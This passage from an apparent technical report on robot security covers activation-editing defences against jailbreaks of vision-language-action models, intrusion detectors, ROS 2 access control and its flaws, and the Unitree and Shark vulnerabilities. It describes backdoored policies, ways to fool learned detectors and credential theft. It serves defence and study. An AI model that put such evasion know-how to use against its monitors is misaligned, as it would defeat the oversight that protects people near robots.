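s = w₁|z₁| + w₂|z₂| + … + w_M|z_M|.

If s exceeds 0.85, the software picks the eight harmful concepts that contribute most and reduces their amounts by 60 per cent. It leaves the rest of h unchanged, and the policy computes its action from the edited values, so the robot keeps working. In the team's tests, 128 concepts with 40 instructions each were enough, and larger dictionaries improved safety only slightly.

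The table shows the percentage of tests in which the harmful behaviour succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without SAFE-Dict | With SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instructions | OpenVLA | 84.7 | 7.8 |
| Openly harmful instructions | π0.5 | 86.3 | 9.1 |
| BadRobot jailbreaks | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| BadRobot jailbreaks | Qwen2-VL | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| RoboPair jailbreaks | LLaVA | 50.3 | 19.5 |

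Only OpenVLA and π0.5 are VLAs; the other three are general vision-language models that choose a robot's next step. On harmless tasks, OpenVLA's success fell from 78.6 to 75.8 per cent and π0.5's from 79.4 to 76.9 per cent. A written safety reminder in OpenVLA's instructions did worse on both harmful and harmless tasks, letting through 41.2 per cent of the harmful ones and cutting success on the harmless ones to 67.4 per cent.

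A further test used household tasks in which dangers appear along the way, and its results are harder to interpret. With SAFE-Dict, the robot completed 59.2 per cent of tasks but completed 72.5 per cent safely. By the paper's definitions, every safe completion is also a completion, so the second figure can't be larger than the first unless the percentages are calculated from different totals.

The method depends on its dictionary of concepts. In tests by Wen and colleagues, harmful behaviour succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time with no defence, 10.9 per cent with a dictionary made for the tasks being tested, and 27.6 per cent with one made for a different set of tasks. They acknowledge that a new kind of hazard may escape detection, and that the method doesn't address failures of perception or unexpected physical contact.

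A poisoned policy that swings the kitchen arm at someone during a brick task may never activate "knife" or "gasoline". A robot that cuts vegetables, however, has to handle knives every day. The harmless test tasks involved few such objects, so they show little about how often the method would interfere with legitimate work. The attack scores also don't show what the robot did instead of the harmful task. If an instruction to move a gasoline can is only partly suppressed, the robot may still leave the can somewhere unsafe.

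### Watching the messages between programs

Some attacks do not alter the robot's policy. If an intruder replaces the policy's commands on the way to the motors, the policy's internal values may look normal at first, but the traffic between the robot's programs changes.

Santoso and Finn (2024), in *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, tested a network traffic detector on the GVR-BOT, a small tracked vehicle from the US Army. The robot runs ROS 1, the older version of the Robot Operating System, which doesn't encrypt its messages. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the researchers overwrote the operator's speed commands with data from another program, and the vehicle stopped obeying the operator.

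In one experiment, researchers recorded 33 quantities from a robot ten times a second for ten minutes, including commanded and actual speeds, motor currents and battery voltage. An attack began about halfway through. The detector turns short stretches of this record into small coloured images, and an image-recognition neural network classifies each one as normal or malicious. The detector requires three matching results in a row to avoid reacting to a single odd reading.

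With one reading per image, the detector was right 99.2 per cent of the time. It caught every malicious sample and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of normal ones. With five readings per image it made no errors, but collecting three images of five readings each takes at least 1.5 seconds. A University of South Australia press release (UniSA, 2023) described the system as 99 per cent successful in preventing an attack, but the paper's figures are for detection.

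These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work elsewhere. Santoso and Finn trained it on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half, so the training data included the same attack on the same vehicle. The attack always came in the later part of a recording, when the battery was lower and the motors may have been warmer. Battery level and motor temperature were among the 33 quantities, so the network may have partly learned to tell early readings from late ones. A fair test would use a new recording with the attack at a different time, and another with a different attack.

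Attacks are much easier to detect with labelled examples, but a robot's owner seldom has any. Boone and Afghah (2025), in *Securing Swarms*, cite an earlier study of message flooding in ROS 2 in which the best detector trained on labelled attacks reached 97 per cent accuracy and one trained without labels reached 64 per cent. They tried to close this gap by training a model on labelled attacks from an industrial water-tank network and transferring what it learned to unlabelled ROS 2 data. The ROS 2 data covered four days and six kinds of attack, including scanning, flooding and crashing a program.

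The detector reached 87.9 per cent accuracy and caught 95.4 per cent of the attack samples. However, its accuracy, precision and recall imply that nearly three quarters of the test samples were attacks and that it flagged roughly a third of the normal ones. On a robot that is rarely attacked, it would raise false alarms much of the time.

Rules written by people don't need training data. *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) proposed linking intruder detection directly to a robot's safety responses. Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024) then built a working prototype, described in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*.

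RIPS joins the robot's network as an ordinary program, listens to the messages and checks them against an administrator's rules. One rule in the paper's example requires a corridor camera's video to come from exactly one program. If a second program starts sending video under the same name, RIPS raises the alert level to "compromised". Other rules can check for out-of-range values or too many running programs. RIPS also accepts alerts from Snort, a conventional intrusion detector for computer networks.

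By default, RIPS checks every half second which programs are present. It needs ROS 2's security features, which are off by default, because a rule about who may send a message is useless if senders can fake their identity. It also needs every message to go to all its recipients at once. Otherwise an intruder could send a false command to the motors and hide it from RIPS.

RIPS can explain every alarm by naming the rule that triggered it, which the learned detectors can't do. But it detects only what its administrator wrote rules for. A backdoored policy sends its commands from the right program, under the right name and within the permitted range, so no rule about traffic would stop it.

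### Tests against attacks and tests against accidents

The detectors faced very different problems in their tests, so nobody can rank them by their scores.

| Detector | What it reads | What it faced in tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Policy's internal values | Accidental failures only |
| SAFE-Dict | Policy's internal values | Deliberate: harmful instructions and jailbreaks |
| Santoso and Finn | Commands and vehicle readings | Deliberate: one attack, also used in training |
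| Boone and Afghah | Network, computer and ROS 2 records | Deliberate: six kinds of attack |
| RIPS | ROS 2 messages and list of programs | Deliberate: cyberattacks on a real TIAGo service robot |

SAFE might still catch some attacks, such as a patch that makes the arm freeze or flail, because the internal values could resemble those of an ordinary failure. It might miss a backdoor that makes the arm do the wrong task well, because that could look like a success. A quality filter for recordings might miss it for the same reason.

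An attacker could also target the detector itself. SAFE is a network of only one or two layers, so someone with copies of both SAFE and the policy could search for a patch that makes the robot fail while its failure score stays low. Someone training a backdoored policy could also shape its internal values so that triggered runs resemble good ones. SAFE and SAFE-Dict both rely on data from the model they are checking, so a detector that uses joint positions or motor currents instead would be harder to fool in this way.

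### What should happen after an alarm

*SAFE* suggests that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. The right choice depends on the detector's confidence and what the robot is doing. Slowing down is the least disruptive response. Halving the kitchen arm's speed doubles the time available to react and cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter, and a false alarm delays the task by only a few seconds.

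The owner can use the same 99 successful runs to set several thresholds. A threshold at the 90th smallest score gives a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, which may be acceptable if the alarm only slows the robot down. A threshold at the 99th smallest gives a rate of 1 per cent and could be used to trigger a stop. Similarly, each alert level in RIPS can put the robot in a different mode, for example with the arm switched off, certain rooms out of bounds or the whole robot halted.

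A small tabletop robot arm can usually stop safely if its motors hold their position and its gripper stays closed. Cutting the power is less safe because the arm can sag and drop what it is carrying.

A walking robot can't simply stop when an alarm goes off. Mid-step, its weight may be beyond the foot on the ground, and it stays up only because the other foot is about to land. In a simple model that treats the robot as a falling pole, a lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground, that is every 0.27 seconds. If its legs freeze for a second at the wrong moment, it will probably fall, perhaps onto the person the alarm was meant to protect.

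Braking hard after a false alarm can also be dangerous for a vehicle in traffic. Suppose a driverless car does this at 20 metres a second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car covers 30 metres before it starts to brake, so it hits the first car even if its brakes are equally good.

Attackers can exploit automatic stops too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, describes how flooding a robot with false messages can trigger a safety shutdown. An intruder who can't steer the robot may still be able to make it stop on a staircase or in a doorway.

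Robots that can't stop safely need a fallback controller, a simple program that takes over from the learned policy and brings the robot to a safe state. A walking robot's controller might finish the step, put both feet down and crouch, while a car's might slow gradually and pull over. Engineers write the controller as fixed rules and test it thoroughly, which is practical because it has so little to do and doesn't need to find bricks or understand instructions.

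The robot must detect the problem, switch controllers and reach a safe state before harm occurs. If the kitchen arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and a child's hand is 10 centimetres away, it has half a second to do all three. SAFE would get new values from SmolVLA only once every 1.7 seconds, so protecting the hand would require a faster sensor or a permanently low speed.

Feng and colleagues propose testing fallback routines by deliberately causing faults and measuring how often and how quickly the robot recovers. For a walking robot, these tests should include alarms at the worst point in a step, because a fallback that works only when the robot is standing still would pass an easier test but fail when needed.

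Calling a person makes sense once the robot is safe or can wait. A remote operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene can't save a falling humanoid, but can decide whether the kitchen arm should carry on. An operator who answers 500 false alarms for every nine attacks is likely to start dismissing them, so it helps if each alarm comes with a reason and a short recording.

The fallback also has to work when an attacker has already broken into the robot's software. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues assume that intruders may control other programs but not RIPS itself. An intruder who could disable the monitor, or keep sending commands to the motors after the fallback took over, could defeat the protection. The fallback therefore needs its own connection to the motors and must be able to override every other program.

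## Access control between a robot's own programs

On many ROS 2 robots, any program can send commands to the motors, so another program could override a fallback controller's commands. ROS 2 comes with optional security tools called SROS2 (Secure ROS 2), which limit the messages each program can send and read. They apply DDS Security, an extension of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), the messaging standard ROS 2 uses by default.

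### Nodes, topics and open access

A ROS 2 robot splits its work among programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another might run the policy, and a third might drive the motors. They exchange messages through named channels called topics. A node publishes messages to a topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives them. Publishers and subscribers don't need to identify each other, so a developer can swap one camera program for another without changing the policy.

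Several nodes can publish to the same topic. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) points out that subscribers cannot tell which node sent a message. If an intruder's program publishes motor commands alongside the policy's, the motor controller receives both and cannot tell them apart.

According to *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022), DDS by default lets any program join the network without authentication and sends messages unencrypted. With security off, a program on the robot's computer or another machine on the same network can therefore list the topics, watch the camera images and send commands to the motors.

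### From a certificate to an encrypted message

To use SROS2, the owner first creates a certificate authority, which is a pair of keys. The private key signs everything the robot's programs should trust. The authority identifies each program with a certificate, a signed file that links a name to a public key. Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can add new programs and rewrite the rules. The robot doesn't need the authority's private key to run, so the owner can store it offline, as the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore* suggests.

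Next, the owner assigns programs to enclaves. An enclave is one identity with one set of permissions, stored in six files, that one or more programs can use. ROS 2 can run several nodes inside a single process to save computing time. White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, explain that such nodes share an identity, permissions and memory, so each can use whatever access the others have.

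The authority then signs two kinds of rule file. The governance file covers the whole network and determines, for example, whether programs without an identity may join and whether messages on each topic need encryption. A permissions file lists the topics that one enclave may publish to and read from. The example in the ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls* ends with a default of "DENY", which forbids any topic not on the list.

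When two programs connect, each sends the other its certificate and a random challenge. Each signs the challenge it receives, which proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The programs also check each other's signed permissions, so the motor controller can refuse commands from the camera program even if an attacker has removed all of the camera program's own checks.

The two programs then agree on a shared secret using a method called Diffie–Hellman. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the other picks b and sends gᵇ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Both can now compute

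(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ,

but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to do so. SROS2 can also use a version based on elliptic curves.

This secret lets the programs exchange message keys safely. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) describes the standard encryption method, AES-GCM, which scrambles each message and attaches a tag that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. The governance file can also specify the tag alone, which leaves the message readable but still reveals tampering.

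### Permissive and enforced modes

ROS 2 has a main switch for security and a separate setting for programs whose security files are missing. The default for that setting is permissive mode, which lets such programs start without any security, while enforced mode prevents them from starting.

The ROS 2 documentation's *Setting up security* shows the difference between permissive and enforced modes with a secured sender and a reader that can't find its security files. In permissive mode, the reader starts but receives nothing because it can't decrypt the messages. In enforced mode, it stops with an error.

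Permissive mode is more dangerous when every program has the same fault. If a mistyped folder name keeps all the programs from finding their security files, they all start unsecured and can talk to each other. The robot works normally, so its developer may believe that the messages are encrypted. The settings are also case-sensitive, so setting the main switch to "True" instead of "true" leaves security off, and "enforce" instead of "Enforce" selects permissive mode. A simple test is to start a program with no credentials and confirm that it can't read or send anything.

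### A camera, a policy and a motor controller

Suppose the kitchen arm's owner rebuilds the arm's software on ROS 2 with three programs, each in its own process and enclave. The owner types instructions directly into the policy program, so the instructions don't need a topic. The permissions could look like this.

| Topic | Who may publish | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Camera program | Policy |
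| Joint positions | Motor controller | Policy |
| Motor commands | Policy | Motor controller |

Real permissions files also allow a few housekeeping topics, which programs use to find each other and to announce changed settings.

Now suppose an attacker takes over the camera program through a flaw in its image software.

| What the attacker tries from the camera program | Security off | SROS2 in enforced mode |
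|---|---|---|
| Send false images to the policy | Works | Works |
| Flood the policy with images | Works | Works |
| Send motor commands | Works | Blocked |
| Read joint positions | Works | Blocked |
| Send false joint positions | Works | Blocked |

SROS2 stops a hijacked camera program from controlling the motors directly, but the program can still do a lot of harm by sending false images. Unlike a printed patch, which changes only part of the scene, the program controls every pixel. It could replay a recording of an empty table while a child reaches across the real one. A second camera with its own program and enclave could reveal the mismatch, provided other software compares the two sets of images.

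Access control stops a hijacked camera program from sending motor commands only if that program can't obtain the policy's credentials. If both programs run under the same user account, the attacker may be able to read the policy's private key from its file. Xia and colleagues found that SROS2 ties an enclave only loosely to a program, so another program with a suitable name can use leaked credentials. The owner should therefore run the programs under separate accounts or in separate containers. Putting the camera and policy nodes in one process would reduce the time spent copying images, but a hijacked camera node could then send motor commands with the policy's permissions.

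A program that is allowed to read a topic can also pass on what it reads. For instance, a hijacked policy could copy images of the kitchen to an unprotected topic. *Decentralized Information Flow Control for ROS2* (Pandya, Kumar and colleagues) presents Picaros, a system that addresses this problem by controlling how programs use data after they receive it.

### When the policy sends the harmful command

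Like RIPS's traffic rules, SROS2 can't stop a hijacked or backdoored control policy from swinging the robot's arm at someone, because the policy must have permission to send motor commands to do its job.

The motor controller can also check what a command contains. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, recommends that every interface in a robot restrict who may communicate and what they may send, and check that it is within safe bounds. A speed limit in the motor controller would stop the fastest swings, but not a slow movement that traps a hand.

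Access control can at least prevent the policy from skipping a more thorough check. The owner adds a fourth program, a command checker, and changes the permissions so that the policy may publish only to a new topic called "proposed commands". The checker reads this topic, and only the checker and the fallback controller may publish motor commands. A hijacked policy can't bypass the checker, because the motor controller won't accept the policy's messages. This design adds an extra message for every command and another program to keep secure.

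These permissions apply to programs on the robot's network. They don't replace a cloud service's check on which customers may control the arm, which is the kind of check that failed at DJI.

### Ways around the permissions

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for flaws with a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a simplified system for any that break a stated rule. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, far too many to model in full, so the team mapped the code that handles communication. They cut the map from 1,283 points to 89 functions by removing error handling, then identified 23 key functions and used them to build a model with two programs and two topics.

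They then wrote six requirements in temporal logic, the language RoboGuard uses for its safety constraints. One requirement is that a program's actual right to publish always matches what the owner declared:

G (actualᵢⱼ = declaredᵢⱼ),

for every program i and topic j. The model checker found sequences of events that broke this rule and others, and the team traced them to four flaws.

| Flaw | What a malicious robot could do | Repair reported in 2022 |
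|---|---|---|
| Old permissions files remain valid | Regain access that the owner had withdrawn | Instructions for revoking certificates by hand |
| New permissions take effect only after a restart | Keep its old access by refusing to restart | No complete repair |
| Default settings sign some message data without encrypting it | Work out which programs communicate | Patches existed, but not in the main version |
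| Example permissions files contain too much | Read about other programs' access in its own file | None in the software; owners must write narrower files |

The attacker in this study fully controls one robot in a team with otherwise correct security settings. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept the permissions for each area it had worked in. It eventually controlled the doors in all of them and shut out the other robots. On three real TurtleBots, false position reports made a victim robot crash into walls and other robots. With its own obstacle avoidance turned on, the victim stopped working instead of crashing.

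Stale permissions matter much more in a warehouse that gives its robots new tasks and permissions all day than for the kitchen arm, whose three programs always do the same jobs.

According to the team's website, *secure sros2*, ROS 2's developers added the revocation measure to the development version in July 2022. According to the paper, this measure was documentation for manual revocation, and a complete, automatic solution was still missing. Three years later, Xia and colleagues found only two ways to cancel an enclave. The owner can wait for it to expire, or replace the security files on every device and restart the programs. The wait can be long, since the sample permissions file in the ROS 2 documentation is valid for ten years. Shorter periods would limit the damage but require more updates and restarts.

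Every flaw the model checker reports is real, but it can't rule out others. Xia and colleagues went on to find more, including one involving the bridge that connects ROS 2 to programs on the unprotected ROS 1. An attacker on the ROS 1 side could use the bridge to send messages to protected ROS 2 topics. ROS 2's developers acknowledged the findings and discussed them at a project meeting. Until the flaw is fixed, connecting a secured robot to ROS 1 through this bridge removes much of its protection.

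Deng and colleagues also built their own defence, in which the sender encrypts each message with a fresh key, encrypts that key separately for each permitted reader, and signs the result. Readers check the signature against a list of approved senders, so they can tell who sent a message. The defence stopped the attacks based on the first three flaws in the table when the team repeated them on the real robots. However, it needs considerably more computing power than SROS2.

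### A tampered package that stole the credentials

In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) got past SROS2 by stealing valid credentials. They tested the attack on a small self-driving car, the Quanser QCar2, which followed a route with four stop signs. Its camera, sign detector, controller and motor interface were separate programs, each with its own enclave.

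The researchers replaced the SROS2 software package with a tampered copy that created credentials as usual but also sent copies of them to an attacker's computer on the same local network. The stolen credentials let the attacker see all of the car's protected topics, which had previously been hidden, and send messages that the car's programs accepted as genuine.

In separate trials, the researchers used forged messages to make the car brake for no reason, turn abruptly, accelerate into a crash and drive past a stop sign. Separate enclaves didn't help because the tampered tool created the credentials for every enclave and so had access to them all. A complete set of SROS2 files also includes the certificate authority's private key, and a thief who has that key can issue new identities. The owner would then have to replace the authority as well as the stolen certificates.

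Sakib and colleagues recommend signed packages, hash checks and secure build systems, which are much the same measures that protect a downloaded model. They also suggest that programs reject physically implausible messages, but this would have limited value here. The researchers made the car miss the stop sign by reporting that the sign was five metres away when it was much closer, and five metres is a plausible distance. A check that compared each reading with the previous one might detect a sudden jump.

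The owner could also create the credentials on a computer with no network connection. That would have stopped this theft, although a tampered tool could still make keys that are easy to guess. Storing private keys in hardware that blocks their export would make them harder to copy.

Gong and colleagues class this attack as a problem of the supporting ecosystem, because it enters through a software supplier even though the harm occurs on the robot. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) reports a survey of 4,429 ROS-related images for Docker, a system for distributing ready-made software. Well-known, verified publishers accounted for 89.8 per cent of 74.7 million downloads, but the other 7.6 million came from about 4,400 less established images. None of this shows that the software is malicious.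 Official sources are also vulnerable. Sakib and colleagues note that in 2019 an intruder broke into the system that builds official ROS packages, and the organisation behind ROS had to replace its signing key.

### Delay and processor use

Deng and colleagues measured how much security adds to processor use on TurtleBots with small onboard computers. Without security, navigation used 42.5 per cent of the processor and exploration used 45.2 per cent. Turning on SROS2 did not raise these figures significantly. The team's own defence raised them to 62.9 and 72.3 per cent, partly because they wrote it in Python, a relatively slow language.

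The defence also added about four milliseconds to each message. On the kitchen arm, an image has to reach the policy and a command has to reach the motor controller, so the two messages would take about eight milliseconds longer, roughly a quarter of the arm's 33-millisecond control step. This delay would hardly matter for a policy that takes two seconds per prediction on a laptop, but it could matter for a fast balance controller.

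The delay tests used messages of up to 4,096 bytes. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600 bytes, 225 times the size of the largest test message, and the kitchen arm's camera would send 30 of them a second. Encrypting those images could take much longer than encrypting short motor commands. Sakib and colleagues cite other studies which found that developers often turned DDS Security off because of its effect on delay and data rates, and large messages like these may be part of the reason. As early as 2018, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* described how a poor choice of security settings can both slow a robot down and leave it insecure.

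### How many robots use it

ROS 2 still leaves its security features off by default. The documentation's *ROS 2 Security* explains that they stay off, even when all the right files are present, until someone turns on the main switch. The current release, Lyrical Luth, was due in May 2026 and will receive updates until May 2031, according to the documentation's *release timeline*. It uses Fast DDS for messaging unless the developer chooses something else.

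Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many ROS 2 robots run with security enabled. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites surveys which found that many systems were only partly configured, even though their developers believed they were using ROS 2 security. An older survey of the ROS community, cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, found that 73 per cent of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent said their organisations had invested at all. That survey asked about security in general and didn't measure SROS2 use, but it suggests that SROS2 use is far from universal.

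### Why developers leave it off

Configuration is probably the biggest obstacle. Each enclave needs its own key, certificate and permissions file, and a developer who adds a topic has to update the permissions, sign them again and restart the program. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues blame poor usability, inexperience and the immaturity of robot security for the gap between the security people want and what they invest in.

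SROS2 has commands that create the files automatically. It can also monitor a running robot and generate permissions for the messages it observes. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to read the result. A program that is already compromised during the recording may get its messages onto the permitted list. The permissions may also leave out the message that the emergency stop needs to work if nobody presses it during the recording.

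Security also makes experimenting harder. Fazzari writes that ROS was designed for trying out and swapping parts, and that the main switch exists to keep experimentation easy. With SROS2 on, the standard tools for inspecting topics need credentials too, and programs that use different vendors' versions of DDS can't communicate securely with each other. A developer can reasonably leave security off while building a first prototype on an isolated network. But the longer the team waits, the more topics it has to write permissions for, and the more likely the robot is to ship without them.

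In the forum thread *ROS2 Security Working Group Online Meeting*, one participant wanted to turn security on by default and make it easier to develop with security enabled. If only the default changed, developers could get used to turning it off, so the tools have to improve too.

Developers who worry about speed can set the governance file to require encryption for some topics and only a tamper-detecting tag for others. The owner of the kitchen arm might encrypt the images for privacy and use only the tag for motor commands, which reveal less. If a robot films nothing private, its images may not need encryption either. The permissions on the motor-command topic should stay in force in both cases, because they stop a hijacked camera program from moving the arm directly.

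## Access control between robots, owners and cloud services

A robot's maker needs separate controls over whose phone may connect to the robot and which customer may drive it through the maker's cloud service, because permissions between the robot's own programs don't cover either. Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoids and four-legged robots, had serious gaps in these access controls in both 2025 and 2026.

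### UniPwn and the shared keys

Owners set up Unitree's robots by sending them a Wi-Fi network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on this connection. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the attack gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

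The robots encrypted their setup messages, but many of them shared the same keys, which were stored in the firmware (the software built into the robot). Makris had already published the keys in July. A robot treated anyone who had the keys as its authenticated user, then used the Wi-Fi details it received without checking that those details were harmless. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, which helps explain why one attack worked on four of them.

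Because the robots shared keys, someone who extracted a key from one could use it to access others. A compromised robot could also find others nearby and take them over without further help from the attacker. Giving each robot its own key would have limited an extracted key to the robot it came from.

On 29 September 2025, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, citing Tech Times, reported that independent researchers had not documented any public firmware patch for UniPwn. A patch may exist, but owners have only Unitree's statement as evidence.

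### Two more flaws in the G1

On 27 August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two more ways to take over a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. Both give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker.

An attacker on the robot's local network can exploit CVE-2026-76639. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the robot exposed its internal messages to that network without requiring a login, stored a key where any program on the robot could read it, and didn't properly check uploaded files. The record rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

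An attacker within Bluetooth range can exploit CVE-2026-76640. The affected robot answered the first setup request from any device, without pairing, and its setup software mishandled Wi-Fi details that were too long. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the vulnerability as missing authentication for a critical function and gives it a severity score of 7.7.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also used one compromised G1 to attack another, but only with two robots in the same room, so it is unknown how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

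### Why a login did not protect the robot's key

The G1 EDU no longer relied on one published key to protect Bluetooth setup. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's explanation of the newer arrangement. A nearby phone could request the robot's key, but the robot sent it encrypted. The phone app then passed the encrypted key to Unitree's cloud service, which alone could decrypt it and returned the usable key.

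This design is reasonable if the cloud returns the key only to the robot's owner, but the cloud returned it to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, and accounts were free. It authenticated users without checking whether they owned the robot. An attacker could therefore log in with their own account and obtain the key to a stranger's robot, much as Azdoufal's own DJI credentials gave him access to other people's vacuums.

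Unitree closed the gap in July 2026. If a is the account making the request and r is the robot, the old rule released the key when

a is logged in,

and the new one releases it when

a is logged in and owner(r) = a.

The new rule took effect in the cloud, so it protected every G1 EDU without owners having to install anything. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) says that the Bluetooth attack now requires either an account linked to the target robot or a key the attacker already has. An attacker can therefore still use an owner's stolen password or a key collected before July. Preventing attacks with previously collected keys would require replacing the keys.

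The ownership check also doesn't fix the faulty setup software or CVE-2026-76639, which doesn't involve an account. Both require new firmware.

### Which firmware repairs the G1

INCIBE lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to both flaws. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed them. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but hadn't said whether the patches were in a public release. The most recent account, published by Modern Robotics on 4 December, names version 1.5.5.0, which Laflamme says Unitree released on 1 September. He says it reportedly blocks his attack, but he hasn't checked this himself.

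The reports differ mainly because they appeared at different times. Owners should install version 1.5.5.0, although its fix remains unverified. Even if the update blocks the attack, it may not repair both flaws. Laflamme used the first flaw to help exploit the second, so repairing only one could have stopped the attack. Until someone tests each flaw separately on 1.5.5.0, owners should keep the robot away from untrusted networks even after updating.

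Owners should also be careful where they get updates. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that in February 2026 the update packages for all current Unitree models relied on key material that an attacker could obtain. The attacker could then alter a package and pass it off as genuine, a problem that secure boot is meant to address.

Modern Robotics reports on a database of published flaws, which the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched in December 2026. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software.

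### Shark's vacuums had separate certificates but shared permissions

Unlike Unitree's robots in 2025, each Shark robot vacuum identified itself to the cloud with its own certificate. The cloud, which ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), kept a record for each vacuum with its settings and any pending commands. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this record to a private inbox.

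The certificates in many Shark robot vacuums carried permissions that let them send messages to other owners' vacuums. A researcher known as tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum he owned and used it to send commands to another of his own. He gained full control of the second vacuum and watched its live camera as it drove around, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). The certificate worked only within one AWS region. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums sent a reply suggesting that they would run such commands. He didn't test the commands on any of these vacuums or take them over.

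The second vacuum was a newer model whose certificate had correctly limited permissions. Its owner was still exposed, because those limits restricted only what the vacuum could send, not what others could send to it. Shark had apparently corrected the permissions for newer vacuums but left the old certificates in use, and one old certificate was enough to reach both older and newer models.

AWS's *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* advises that a device's permissions should generally cover that device and few or no others. The maker can write one rule with a placeholder, which AWS fills in with the name of the connecting device, instead of naming each vacuum by hand. AWS also has an automatic audit that looks for rules as broad as Shark's and rates them critical, so Shark could have found the mistake without an outside researcher.

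Tokay0 sent Shark's parent company the details on 11 March 2026 and recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July. As with Unitree's ownership check, the repair was in the cloud, so owners didn't have to do anything.

| Case | Separate credential for each robot | Limit that was missing | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | No | Any holder of the shared keys counted as the user | Four Unitree models within Bluetooth range |
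| G1 EDU over Bluetooth, before July 2026 | Yes | The cloud gave a robot's key to any account | Any G1 EDU within Bluetooth range |
| Shark, before 20 July 2026 | Yes | A certificate's permissions covered other vacuums | Vacuums across an AWS region |

A separate identity lets the cloud give each robot different permissions, but somebody still has to write narrow ones.

### Controlling access from the factory to resale

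In a well-secured design, each robot generates its own secret key in the factory, and the maker records only the matching public key. The maker then has no list of secret keys for an intruder to steal.

When the robot arrives, a member of the lab presses a button on its body, which lets the robot accept a new phone for two minutes. The robot and the phone each display a six-digit code, and the person confirms that the codes match, in case somebody else nearby is trying to connect at the same time. UniPwn could not have spread from robot to robot if every new connection had required a button press. A compromised humanoid could press the button on another robot, though, so a lab with several humanoids might want to put the buttons behind locked panels.

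The robot then signs a statement naming the lab's account, and the cloud records that account as the owner. The signature proves that someone confirmed the account at the robot itself. A serial number is much weaker evidence of ownership, as tokay0's count of 1.5 million in a day shows.

The owner may want to give other people limited access. A student might need to drive the robot for an afternoon but have no reason to install software or watch the cameras at night. For this, the cloud can issue a signed permission containing the robot's identity r, a list of allowed actions A, an expiry time T and an ownership number n. The robot knows its own identity R and current ownership number N. It carries out command c at time t only if the signature is valid and

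r = R, c ∈ A, t < T and n = N.

The first condition would have protected the newer Shark vacuum, because a permission issued for one vacuum would not work on another, even if the cloud delivered it. The robot has to check this itself, or the lab would be exposed to errors in the cloud service.

If permissions expire after 15 minutes, a thief who copies one can use it for at most that long. But a user's phone has to renew its permission four times an hour, so the robot needs a safe response when the connection drops in the middle of a task. It also needs a clock that an intruder can't set back to reuse an expired permission.

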